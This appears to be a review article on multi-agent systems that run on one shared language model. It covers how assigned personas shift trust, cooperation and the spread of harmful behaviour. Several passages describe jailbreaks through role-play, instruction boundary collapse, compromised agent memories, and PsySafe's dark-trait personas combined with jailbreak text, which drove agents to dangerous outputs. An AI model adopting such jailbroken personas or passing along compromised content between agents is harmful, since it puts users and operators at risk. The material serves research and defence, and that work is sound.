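# Role-playing agents built on one language model: how assigned personas shape interaction and the spread of harmful behaviour

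## How one model becomes many agents

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a continuation. An agent is such a model run in a loop. Software gives the model its instructions and the latest events, and the model writes an output. The software carries out any action the output calls for, such as sending a message or saving a note, and feeds the result back to the model for the next round. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A multi-agent system is several of these loops exchanging text.

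According to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), most multi-agent frameworks run every agent on the same trained model and vary only the prompts, the tools and the agent's place in the workflow. The trained model that produces an agent's words is its backbone, and agents that run on the same model have a shared backbone. A short text called the persona prompt often distinguishes these agents by giving each one a name, a gender, a personality or a job. Researchers have used groups of such agents to study how an assigned identity changes the way agents treat one another, and how harmful behaviour spreads from one agent to the rest.

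### Same weights, different context

Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which outputs are likely after which inputs. Talking to the model afterwards does not change them, so two agents built on the same model can differ only through their context, which is all the text and images the model reads before it produces its next output. An agent's context typically contains the persona prompt, the conversation so far, descriptions of its tools and what they returned, and anything the software has fetched from memory. Memory is whatever the agent stores between exchanges and can read later, and retrieval is the step that selects an item from it.

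*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* puts this in symbols. Agent *i* is a triple (*b*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *τ*ᵢ): a backbone, a set of instructions and a set of tools. If every agent has the same backbone *b*, then the message that agent *i* writes at step *t* is a draw from

*b*( · | *p*ᵢ, *h*ₜ₋₁),

where *h*ₜ₋₁ is the history visible at that point. The agent's name and character enter only through *p*ᵢ. It follows that a single running copy of the model, given each agent's instructions in turn along with the same history, produces the same distribution of transcripts as a set of separate agents would. The proof is a short induction: both arrangements draw the first message from the same distribution, so they reach the same histories with the same probabilities, and so on for each later step. It needs three conditions. Tools must behave deterministically, the order of turns must depend only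 on the visible history and tool results, and any randomness in choosing words must be absent or common to both arrangements. Where agents keep private memories, the single copy would also need a separate history for each of them.

### Why developers use one backbone

The reasons for using one model are largely practical. Giving each agent its own model adds another choice for every role, alongside its prompt, tools and position, which multiplies the number of possible combinations. Many systems that design workflows automatically therefore default to one model. *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA* (2026) also notes that separate models may add complexity and cost.

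Using one copy of a model for all the roles can also save computation. A language model can store its intermediate results for text it has already processed (in a key-value cache), but different models cannot share a cache. When a single copy plays every role, each step requires roughly just processing the new text and writing the reply. Separate agents without a shared cache reprocess the text they have in common at each step. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tested this approach, mostly on GPT-4o-mini, in coding, mathematics, question answering and planning. It found that one copy playing every role performed about as well as the multi-agent version, at lower cost. Because the single copy still received the role prompts, this result is evidence only against the need for separate running copies.

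The remaining motive is variety. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents with the same job compete for work while running on the same model, by default Gemini-3.5-flash-lite. In most roles, the researchers give each agent a different system prompt so that the competitors are not identical. A system prompt is the standing instruction at the start of an agent's context, and it usually contains the persona prompt. Someone simulating a town or a market needs only a paragraph of text per inhabitant to get a population that looks diverse. It is less clear how deep that diversity goes, and the first large simulation of this kind gave some reason for doubt.

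### Two early systems

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a small virtual town, Smallville, and populated it with 25 characters, all running on the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT. At the start, only Sam knew of his plan to run for mayor, and only Isabella knew of her plan for a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, eight of the 25 agents knew of Sam's candidacy and thirteen knew of the party. The researchers traced each agent's claim to know the news to a particular dialogue in its memory, which rules out lucky guesses. Five of the twelve agents who had heard about the party turned up. No one scripted the spread. Agents mentioned the news in conversation, and the software stored the conversation and retrieved it when they later talked to someone else.

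(Words like "knew" and "mentioned" are convenient here. Park and colleagues add a footnote that such phrasing is shorthand and does not suggest human-like agency.)

The characters also shared traits that nobody had written into their personas. They were formal and very agreeable, which the researchers tentatively attributed to instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. Isabella received suggestions for her party that had little to do with her character, such as a Shakespeare reading, and rarely turned one down. By the end she said she was interested in English literature. Another agent, Yuriko, said that her neighbour Adam Smith, a fictional townsman, had "authored Wealth of Nations". That detail came from the backbone model's general knowledge of the real economist, because a persona prompt adds to a model's existing knowledge and habits but replaces little of them.

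The same year, Li, Hammoud and colleagues had two gpt-3.5-turbo agents work together on a task in *CAMEL*. In their main example, a stock trader and a Python programmer build a trading bot. A system message assigns each agent its role before the conversation begins. The trader then gives one instruction at a time and the programmer answers each with a solution. Both agents see the full history of these messages when they write their next ones. Human raters preferred the pair's solution to a single answer from the same model in 76.3% of comparisons and the single answer in 10.4%, with the rest draws. The comparison somewhat favours the pair, because GPT-4, a stronger model, had first condensed their conversation into one solution. Li and colleagues also found that the programmer sometimes began giving instructions and the trader followed them, even though both system messages included a rule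 against switching roles. Later work studied this fault in more depth.

### One exchange, step by step

Park and colleagues published the prompts they used in Smallville, so we can see how one model plays many agents. One example is a conversation between John Lin, who runs a pharmacy, and his son Eddy.

1. **Persona.** John starts as one paragraph: his job, his liking for helping people, his wife Mei, his son who studies music theory, his opinions of the neighbours. The software cuts the paragraph at its semicolons and files each piece as a memory. John's identity and his later experiences are thus the same kind of text in the same store.

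2. **Observation.** Late one afternoon John is home early. The game server adds a line to his memory: he has seen Eddy taking a short walk.

3. **Retrieval.** The software searches John's memory for his relationship to Eddy and for anything related to what Eddy is doing. Every record gets a score,

 score = recency + importance + relevance,

 with each term rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every simulated hour since the record last came up. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model itself assigned when the record was created. Relevance is the similarity between the record and the query, computed from lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each. The highest-scoring records that fit go into the context. Here they include the fact that Eddy is working on a composition and likes to walk while thinking about music.

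4. **Message.** The model now reads a summary of John, the time, the observation and the retrieved facts, and the prompt asks what John would say. The output is a question about how the composition is going.

5. **Reply.** John's question counts as an event for Eddy. The software retrieves what Eddy has stored about John, puts it in a fresh context with Eddy's own summary and the dialogue so far, and calls the same model again. Eddy answers that it is going well and that the walks clear his head.

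6. **Storage.** The exchange enters the agents' memories, and later retrievals can find it.

One model wrote both sides of this conversation. The memory scoring also affects how content persists. Recency is measured from the last retrieval, so a record that is retrieved often stays easy to find. The same model rates importance for every agent, so an item rated highly in one agent's memory will tend to be rated highly in its neighbour's.

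### Three routes from one agent to another

The example shows two of the ways one agent's output becomes part of another's input. The first is the live message. John's question is in Eddy's context when the model writes Eddy's reply, so it affects that reply immediately.

The second is the stored record. In a morning scene from the same town, Eddy told John about his composition in a quick chat before class. Mei, who got up after Eddy had left, asked John about him and learned about the composition.

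*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which simulated up to a million agents, used a far more mechanical form of storage. Each agent had a short text history and an album of pictures. In every chat, the questioning agent writes a plan, the software retrieves the picture that best matches it, and the agent asks its partner about the picture. The software then adds the question and answer to both agents' histories, but adds the picture only to the answering agent's album. The histories and albums have fixed lengths, so once they are full, each new item replaces the oldest.

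A shared file is the third route. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had several coding agents work in one file system, where any agent could open what another had written. The agents could also message each other directly and keep notes in a memory file, and those notes can remain after a conversation is deleted. In some systems, the text that defines an agent's identity is also stored in such a file, which the agent can edit.

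Designers can narrow these routes. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), each agent has its own context, and agents exchange information only through tools and their results. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, in which a sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and return a summary of one or two thousand. A narrower route remains, because the summary is still text that one agent writes and another reads.

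If a memory system saves incoming text and images unchanged, the architecture spreads them without any agent having to adopt them, as Papadopoulos and colleagues point out. In other cases, content spreads only if an agent adopts it and writes it out again for others. Changing the storage software may stop the first kind of spread, but stopping the second depends on how the model responds to what it reads.

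### A persona described and a persona acted out

Persona prompts differ in how strongly they direct an agent to act in character. Gu and colleagues built theirs by drawing properties at random from lists. One agent, Xar, is a snooty female frog whose hobby is nature, and another, Omarquy, is a lazy male deer. In one version of the simulation, the prompt lists these properties with an instruction to consider them. When Omarquy's partner asks what is growing in a hanging planter, Omarquy answers that it is a small potted plant with green leaves, which gives no sign that the speaker is lazy or a deer.

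The other version keeps the same list of biographical facts but tells the agent to behave as the named character. Replies become longer and more varied. Both versions use the same language model, so the few added words of instruction account for the change. An experiment that reports no effect of personality may therefore have tested a persona that was in the context but that the model hardly used. It's worth checking which kind of prompt a study used before interpreting its result.

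### Refusal and jailbreaks

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. The effects of this training are stored in the weights, so all agents built on the same model start with the same refusals and the same gaps in them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what this training should prevent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists role-play and persona adoption among the known jailbreak methods, which is one reason to ask whether an assigned persona changes an agent's behaviour even when nobody intends an attack. A jailbroken agent can also do more harm than a jailbroken chatbot, because it can use its tools as well as write objectionable text.

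Another agent's message can have this effect because models do not reliably separate instructions from material they are only supposed to read, a failure that Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*. Messages from other agents, retrieved notes and the operator's instructions all reach the model as text in one context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports that a model often complies with harmful requests more readily as an agent than as a chatbot.

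*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks and defences for agents, found that recent models resist many attacks without extra protection. But it also found that an agent can give a safe final answer while its memory remains compromised. When agents use their memories in later conversations, a harmless reply is therefore weak evidence that an agent has nothing harmful to pass on.

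## Assigned social identity and which agents are believed

An agent's context usually includes some description of whoever sent the last message. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) tested whether this description alone changes how readily one agent accepts another's claim. They assigned a gender or a race to agents built on the same language model and counted how often each agent yielded to its partner.

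*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) gave an earlier hint that social identity might affect which agents are believed. It had agents decide how much money to entrust to another player, and most models sent more to women than to men. However, the game involved no argument and no claim to accept or reject.

### Tasks, models and personas

Li and colleagues used two tasks. In collaborative problem-solving, two agents start with different answers to a multiple-choice question, one right and one wrong, and revise them after reading each other's reasoning. The researchers took 455 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry from the GPQA benchmark, dropping those that the models always got right or always got wrong. In persuasion, one agent holds a stance on a political, ethical or social claim and its partner argues for the opposite stance. The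 researchers kept 854 claims after removing any that explicitly concerned gender or race.

The experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The agents were given five gender personas (woman, man, trans woman, trans man, non-binary) and four racial ones (White, Black, Asian, Hispanic). The persona prompt contained "You are" followed by the label, then an instruction to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities. Each agent also saw its partner's label, because the prompts used it to refer to the partner.

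Before assigning personas, the researchers had the three models write the opening messages, which they then reused unchanged under every label. They also swapped the starting positions so that each persona began with the right answer as often as the wrong one.

In the first stage, one of the two agents had a persona and the other, the default agent, had none. Runs in which neither agent had a persona were the baseline.

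### Trustworthiness and insistence

The trustworthiness of a persona *p* is the share of trials in which the default agent gives up its own position for that of the persona agent:

*T*(*p*) = (trials in which the default agent adopts *p*'s position) / (all trials).

Insistence is the share of trials in which the persona agent does not give way to the default agent:

*I*(*p*) = 1 − (trials in which *p* adopts the default agent's position) / (all trials).

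One of the claims is that punishment should fit the criminal. In a trustworthiness trial, the default agent starts out supporting this claim, reads a prepared argument labelled "White" that tailoring sentences to individuals invites bias, and then states its stance again. If it now opposes the claim, the trial counts towards *T*(White). The researchers repeat the trial with the same argument labelled "Black", then with each of the other labels on the list. In an insistence trial, the persona agent replaces the default agent as the reader of the argument.

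Li and colleagues published a longer exchange on this claim, run on GPT-4o with personas on both sides. A Black agent supported the claim against three White persuaders and changed its stance in the third round. When the labels were swapped and the opening texts kept the same, the White agent facing three Black persuaders changed its stance in the first round. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so the totals are stronger evidence.

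### Which personas agents gave way to

Trustworthiness in the persuasion task, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | No persona | Woman | Man | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 77.0 | 71.6 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 38.3 | 44.6 | 40.8 | 34.6 | 47.5 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4 | 80.4 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 79.2 | 79.4 |

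The White persona had the lowest trustworthiness of the four racial personas in all six combinations of model and task. It also scored below the no-persona baseline in every combination except problem-solving on Gemini-1.5-Pro. Men scored lowest of the five genders in four combinations, but they were the most trusted gender in problem-solving on DeepSeek-V3. They scored slightly below the no-persona baseline in that combination and above it in the other five, so men were mostly less trusted only in comparison with agents given other personas.

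The gap between the most and least trusted personas averaged 6.7 percentage points across models and tasks. In persuasion, the gap was statistically significant at the 1% level on all three models. In problem-solving, it ranged from 1.3 points (gender, GPT-4o) to 10.8 points (gender, Gemini-1.5-Pro). With 455 questions run twice, two independent rates near 50% would differ by a couple of points by chance, so the smallest gaps deserve little weight.

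The abstract of *From Single to Societal* also describes men and White personas as less insistent, but the detailed scores only partly support this. In problem-solving, the White persona gave way most often on Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3, but on GPT-4o the Black persona did. In persuasion, women were the least insistent gender on GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, and White personas on Gemini-1.5-Pro were about as insistent as any. The average gap in insistence was 4.7 points. Having a persona at all had a larger effect on Gemini-1.5-Pro. An agent without one kept its answer to a science question 59.2% of the time, compared with less than half the time for an agent with a racial persona.

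### Agents that share a persona

Next, Li and colleagues gave both agents a persona. The two tendencies roughly added up, so agents gave way most often when their own persona yielded easily and their partner's persona was one that others trust. On DeepSeek-V3, for example, agents playing men adopted the stance of agents playing women in 78.8% of persuasion trials, while agents playing trans women adopted the stance of agents playing non-binary people in 71.8%.

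Agents also yielded more often to partners who shared their persona, a pattern social psychologists call in-group favouritism. In persuasion on Gemini-1.5-Pro, agents of the same race persuaded each other 46.0% of the time, compared with 33.7% across all pairs. On GPT-4o the figures were 69.8% and 64.0%. Pairs with the same persona had the higher rate in eleven of the twelve comparisons, though in two of those, both for gender in problem-solving, the difference was less than a percentage point. The pattern cannot result from one persona being trusted more by everyone, because both averages include every persona equally often as speaker and as listener.

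Two later experiments found the same favouritism with other kinds of identity. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one-sentence biographies and varied how closely a peer's resembled the agent's own. On a hard general-knowledge benchmark, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer in 38.3% of trials when a similar peer gave it and in 30.8% when a dissimilar peer gave the same answer. Some of this difference may reflect a judgement about expertise, since in the paper's sample prompt the agent is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis.

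In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) told a model that it belonged to Group Blue and showed it seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Across 12 open-weight models, the model switched to that answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group, 16.4% when the peers were also Blue and 4.2% when they were Green. Expertise can't explain these differences, because the colours were meaningless. Putting the peers in the other group reduced switching more than putting them in the same group increased it.

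### More rounds and larger groups

In single-round tests, the persona agent delivers a prepared message. Over several rounds, the agents write their own messages, so a persona can also affect the arguments they make. Li and colleagues ran two agents, one with a White persona and one with a Black persona, for five rounds. After the fifth round, on GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, Black agents persuaded White agents nearly 10 points more often than the reverse. On DeepSeek-V3, the difference grew from 20 points in the first round to 24 in the fifth. Adding persuaders widened the difference on Gemini-1.5-Pro from 10 points to 27.

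In problem-solving, groups that had talked for five rounds settled on the woman's original answer about 8 points more often than on the man's. In one published example on Gemini-1.5-Pro, a woman and a man disagree about a physics question, and each adopts the other's answer after the first round. After more discussion, they agree on the woman's original answer. When the researchers swap the starting answers, the pair again settles on the woman's, which is now wrong.

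Labels therefore affected how often groups were right. Among six-agent groups on GPT-4o that reached agreement, 67.9% settled on the correct answer when the Black agents had started with it, and 58.6% when the White agents had. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern at every group size, but on Gemini-1.5-Pro the effect reversed between two-agent and six-agent groups. Pairs settled on the correct answer more often when the Black agent had started with it (67.3% against 50.5%), while groups of six did so more often when the White agents had (71.3% against 58.5%).

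### What the label changes

Both agents have the same weights, so a consistent difference in treatment must come from the text that distinguishes them. For the trustworthiness score, the persona agent wrote its argument before it was assigned a persona, and the default agent had no persona. Only the word identifying the partner to the default agent varied. The score therefore measures how the model reacts to that word, not how a persona agent behaves.

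Insistence is harder to interpret, because the persona agent does its own reasoning and is instructed to mirror its persona's abilities. If the model acts out a stereotype of lower ability, it may give way because it reasons worse. Li and colleagues checked this by having each persona answer the questions alone. Accuracy differed by 2.2 to 5.7 points between the best and worst personas, which they considered too little to explain the results. Their argument is convincing for Gemini-1.5-Pro but less so for the other two models, whose accuracy gaps were larger than their insistence gaps in the same task.

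Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, offer a simple model of how a label could work. They studied debates between agents with the same backbone and no personas, where each answer carried only the label "self" or "peer". Suppose an agent's support for each possible answer is a number α. On reading a response, it adds a weight *w* to the answer given, and *w* depends on who gave it. When the agent disagrees with its peer, the chance that it switches minus the chance that it stays is

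[(α_peer − α_own) + (*w*_peer − *w*_own)] / (total support after the update).

The first bracket reflects the agent's existing view of the two answers, and the second reflects only the labels, so removing the labels should make the second bracket zero. On one benchmark, removing them cut the difference for Qwen-32B from 0.608 to 0.024. A persona label may act similarly, by raising or lowering *w*_peer. Consistent with this, hiding the peers' biographies removed most of the favouritism that Lei and colleagues measured.

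### Wording, names and reasoning

Li and colleagues used one wording for all their personas. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common ways to write a persona prompt, from a plain statement of gender or ethnicity to a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Small differences between these wordings can change the model's output.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared several ways of conveying a user's identity to a chatbot. They tested 24 combinations of task and attribute (age, gender or race), and found significant differences between groups in one of them when the only cue was a name in the system prompt, but in 20 when the user's message stated the attribute outright. These personas belonged to users, so the numbers do not transfer directly to agents. Still, Li and colleagues used explicit labels and repeated the partner's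 label in the conversation, which is close to the strongest cue Weeber and colleagues tested. Agents that differ only in names, like Isabella and Sam, may show much weaker effects.

How much agents reason also affects how easily they are swayed. In the single-round persuasion trials, Li and colleagues had the agent state its stance without a justification, because Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 otherwise rarely changed stance in the first round. Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning cut conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and made most group effects statistically insignificant, though a small effect of the colour labels remained. Reasoning may partly explain why the labels mattered more in persuasion than in problem-solving, where agents explained their answers. It can't fully explain this, because the differences in persuasion persisted over five rounds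 in which agents did give their reasons.

### A contrary result on newer models

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested recent OpenAI and Anthropic models and found that an average trust score can hide a second kind of bias. In their task, the model must work out which of two urns chips are drawn from, one mostly red and one mostly blue. It sees one chip itself and reads another participant's report of a second. It must first estimate how reliable the reporter is from only a short description. An estimate of one half means the report carries no information and the model ignores it.

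In the most extreme configuration, the model ignored reporters described as Black 46% of the time and those described as white 9% of the time. When it did assess them, it trusted the Black reporters slightly more, which matches the direction Li and colleagues found. If π is the share of reports the model ignores and *d* is the average reliability it assigns to the others, a reporter's overall reliability is

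(1 − π)*d* + π/2.

Suppose *d* is 0.72 for Black reporters and 0.70 for white ones. With the two rates above, overall reliability is about 0.62 and 0.68, so Black reporters look more trusted but have less influence. When the models ignored a report, their outputs usually gave impartiality as the reason. The stated reasons also depended on particular words, and cited race for "Black" but never for "Indigenous".

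Results conflict on how to reduce such biases. Lei and colleagues got the largest reduction on GPT-4o by telling the agent to disregard its similarity to a peer. When Arnold and colleagues told their models to treat descriptions as irrelevant, the models ignored most reporters, including those with no description. Scoring the models' trust against the truth over twelve rounds worked better, bringing the racial gap below 0.02 in four of five configurations.

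Assigned jobs also affect how persuasive an agent is. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) paired agents in roles such as principal and teacher, and the higher-status agent was more persuasive on all six models. The advantage ranged from 1.6 to 6.4 points and was 2.5 on GPT-5.

### Whose claims travel

These persona effects were smaller than the effect of starting with the correct answer. In problem-solving without personas, agents that started with the correct answer kept it more often than agents that started with a wrong answer kept theirs. The difference was 13 percentage points on GPT-4o, 26 on Gemini-1.5-Pro and 34 on DeepSeek-V3. Gaps between personas in the same task ranged from about 1 to 11 points. Persona labels should have no effect, but their effect was sometimes a third or more of the effect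 of correctness.

A modest bias could matter more when a claim has to pass through several agents. On GPT-4o, the default agent adopted a White persona's position 66.4% of the time and a Black persona's 77.5% of the time. At those rates, a claim passed along three times would be accepted at every step about 29% of the time if every sender had a White persona and 47% if every sender had a Black persona. This calculation is rough because members of real groups hear a claim more than once, hear objections to it, and may believe it without repeating it.

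Agents do relay claims, however. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed 18 to 42 agents running on the same model in a simulated social network and told one or two of them to argue for a position. Agents that were not told to persuade also passed influence on, though less than the persuaders did. When two persuaders argued for opposite sides, opinions ended up close to the position the model favoured when there was no conversation. A persona may therefore be less able to spread a claim that the underlying model already tends to reject.

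Li and colleagues measured conformity, not the spread of harmful content. None of their agents was trying to jailbreak a partner, and an agent that changes its answer to a physics question may not have stored anything it will pass on. The agents also lost nothing by changing their answers. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) points out the same limit in earlier experiments with group labels. Experiments with games and payoffs can test whether personas change what agents do when they have something to gain or lose.

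Soffer and colleagues tested whether one peer who gave the right answer could keep a model from following a majority that gave a wrong one. The peer made almost no difference when it belonged to the same group as the majority and the model. When it belonged to the other group, the model followed the wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time instead of 16.7%.

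## How assigned characters change cooperation and harmful conduct

In a game with payoffs, unlike in the persuasion trials, an agent can lose points by staying in character. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested whether agents follow the payoffs or their assigned role when the two conflict.

### A climate game with four players

Four agents built on the same language model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each makes one choice without seeing the others'. The industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, the government regulates or doesn't, the activist campaigns or doesn't, and the citizen buys cheap or green products. These choices have 16 possible outcomes, and a table lists each player's payoff for every outcome.

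An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. If *a*\* is the outcome and *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, this means that

*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ\*, *a*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ\*)

for every player *i* and every alternative choice *a*ᵢ, where *a*₋ᵢ\* stands for the choices of the other three.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad wrote 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, the outcome in which everyone takes the environmental option is an equilibrium and its opposite is not. In the other 12 it is the other way round, for example because a trade embargo has cut off the parts that clean factories need. The industrialist's payoffs in one of these 12, a debt crisis, are as follows:

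| Government | Activist | Citizen | Industrialist pollutes | Industrialist produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | No campaign | Cheap | 15.0 | −0.5 |
| No regulation | No campaign | Green | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| No regulation | Campaign | Cheap | 13.5 | −0.5 |
| No regulation | Campaign | Green | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| Regulation | No campaign | Cheap | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| Regulation | No campaign | Green | 11.0 | 2.5 |
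| Regulation | Campaign | Cheap | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Regulation | Campaign | Green | 9.5 | 3.0 |

In every row, the industrialist scores 6.5 to 15.5 points more by polluting than by producing cleanly. An industrialist that maximizes its payoff will therefore pollute whatever it expects the others to do, so no outcome in which it produces cleanly can be an equilibrium. To confirm that the all-polluting outcome is an equilibrium, we would need to make the same comparison for each of the other three players, holding everyone else's choice fixed.

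The experiment varied whether agents received a persona and whether they saw the full payoff table or had to infer the incentives from a story. The personas describe mixed motives. The industrialist, for instance, likes profit but worries that scandals will bring regulation. Agents without a persona were told only that they were players in a strategic game. The agents ran on Qwen2.5 (7B and 32B), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are small open models that are now old.

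### Payoffs against roles

With the payoffs visible, groups reached an equilibrium in the following percentages of runs:

| Model | Pollution pays, persona | Pollution pays, no persona | Green pays, persona | Green pays, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 90.0 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 65.0 | 97.6 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 93.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 90.2 | 50.2 |

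When agents had only the story, personas made little difference to how often groups reached equilibrium. Groups reached it in 89% to 100% of runs in scenarios that favoured green choices, and in at most 7% in scenarios that favoured pollution. But personas made groups choose the environmental option more often. In the scenarios that favoured pollution, all four agents chose it in 28% to 58% of runs with personas and 15% to 27% without.

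Agents with personas may still have considered their payoffs despite the zeros in the table, because an equilibrium needs all four agents and a single activist who campaigns anyway can prevent it. If each agent independently followed its payoffs half the time, the group would reach equilibrium in about 6% of runs. In one published example, a Qwen2.5-7B industrialist with a persona cites payoffs of 15.0 and 14.0 and pollutes. No group with personas and visible payoffs ended up all green in these scenarios either, so their choices must have been mixed.

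The text that replaced the persona also told agents to choose on the basis of the payoff information, so the jump from 0% to 90% reflects the combined effect of removing the persona and adding that instruction. One of the seven persona wordings that Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried keeps the persona and adds a similar instruction, which could separate the two effects. However, they don't report results for that wording alone, only that the seven wordings together produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario.

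The results for green scenarios are a further reason for caution. An agent that worked out its best choice should do well in both kinds of scenario, but Qwen2.5-32B without personas did very well in one and very badly in the other. Telling a model that it is a player in a strategic game also gives it a role, and perhaps that role pushes it towards whatever looks selfish, whether or not that is its best choice.

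Each combination of model, scenario and condition ran five times. Zero successes in five runs is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as 45%, so the results for any single scenario are weak evidence. Pooling the 12 scenarios gives 60 runs per condition, and the gap between 0 and 54 successes (90%) is far too large to be chance. But the model settings allowed little randomness, so repeats of one scenario are not independent evidence. A different set of 12 scenarios could give a rate far from 90%.

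### Split or Steal

A longer game lets agents punish and forgive. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had agents play 15 rounds against a "virtual human", which was GPT-4.1 mini with a fixed prompt and no persona. In each round, the two players chatted in Portuguese and then chose at the same time whether to split or steal. Each got 3 points if both split and 1 if both stole. If only one stole, it got 5 and the other got nothing.

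A player scores more in any single round by stealing, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other player splits and 1 instead of 0 if the other player steals. But over the whole game, two players who always split get 45 points each, while two who always steal get 15 each. Cooperation can therefore be a sensible strategy here, unlike clean production in the debt crisis.

The researchers wrote 20 personas, including a trusting psychology student, a self-interested car salesman and a mechanic cheated by business partners. They ran each persona on four open models (Ministral 3B, phi4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B) at two randomness settings, totalling 160 sessions and 2,400 rounds. Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%.

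Trusting and dutiful personas cooperated most. Self-interested personas and a group labelled "analytical" stole more often, and the analytical group had the lowest share of mutual splitting. That group contains only two characters, a detached reasoner and a gambler, so its result reflects only those two. The opponent is another weakness, as Leon and colleagues acknowledge, because its prompt set no policy for when to split, so it did not provide a constant baseline for comparing personas. Agents running on Ministral often announced their decision at the end of their chat message, which may have influenced the opponent's choice.

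In both studies, the effect of a persona depended on the underlying model. Llama hardly changed its behaviour in the climate game, and phi4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, whoever they were playing. Models in both studies also generally tended to make the socially approved choice. In the climate game, even the profit-minded industrialist often produced cleanly when it was given only the story.

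This lean towards cooperation makes an agent easier to exploit when the other player doesn't share it. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) changed a model's internal activity, rather than using a persona prompt, to make it more agreeable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game with the same structure as Split or Steal). The median rate of troublemaking fell to zero, but the rate at which the other player could exploit the agent rose from 0 to 0.44.

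### Personas that are themselves hostile

Models seem to play selfish characters less well than good ones. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of the time play 800 fictional characters, divided equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Language models scored each portrayal, starting from 5 points and deducting for inconsistencies with the character. The average score was 3.21 for paragons and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters (3.14) and egoists (2.71), so the difficulty begins with ordinary self-interest. Models often replaced scheming with crude aggression.

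A poorly played villain can still do harm, and early models did a good deal of it. In *PsySafe*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave agents dark personality traits that inverted ordinary moral values. They combined the traits with jailbreak text, which in some runs also arrived through the user's request. Most of the experiments ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also judged whether each reply was dangerous. The researchers used two measures:

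- **Process danger rate:** the share of conversations in which any agent does something dangerous.
- **Joint danger rate:** the share in which all agents do so in the same round.

One system Zhang and colleagues tested, AutoGen, had a planner and an assistant talk for three rounds. On harmless tasks, the process danger rate was 2.0% without an attack and 100% with the full combined attack. Under that attack, the joint rate fell from 51.0% in the first round to 41.3% in the third. On harmful tasks it was lower, falling from 13.6% to 7.5%. The researchers suggest that an openly dangerous request triggers the model's safety training, and that the build-up of dangerous text has the same effect in later rounds. On Vicuna-13B, an open model with weak safeguards, the joint rate on harmless tasks instead rose from 76.6% to 90.0%.

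Tests on a smaller set of tasks show how much of this came from the personas. Without the dark traits, the remaining jailbreak text produced something dangerous in only 3.3% of harmless tasks. With the traits but without the text that pressed agents to act on them, the process rate was 85.0% but the joint rate never exceeded 1.6%. Dark traits were therefore enough to make one agent's work dangerous, but rarely its partner's as well. A "doctor" agent that rewrote the instructions of any agent that scored badly on a personality test cut the process rate on harmless tasks from 100% to 21.6% and the joint rate to zero, with the same backbone.

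The personality test was a less reliable guide to dangerous behaviour. Agents that scored higher, meaning they described themselves as more ruthless, generally behaved more dangerously. But GPT-4 Turbo scored 99 out of 108, compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo's 85, and its agents were never both dangerous in the same round of a harmless task.

### Hostile players on newer models

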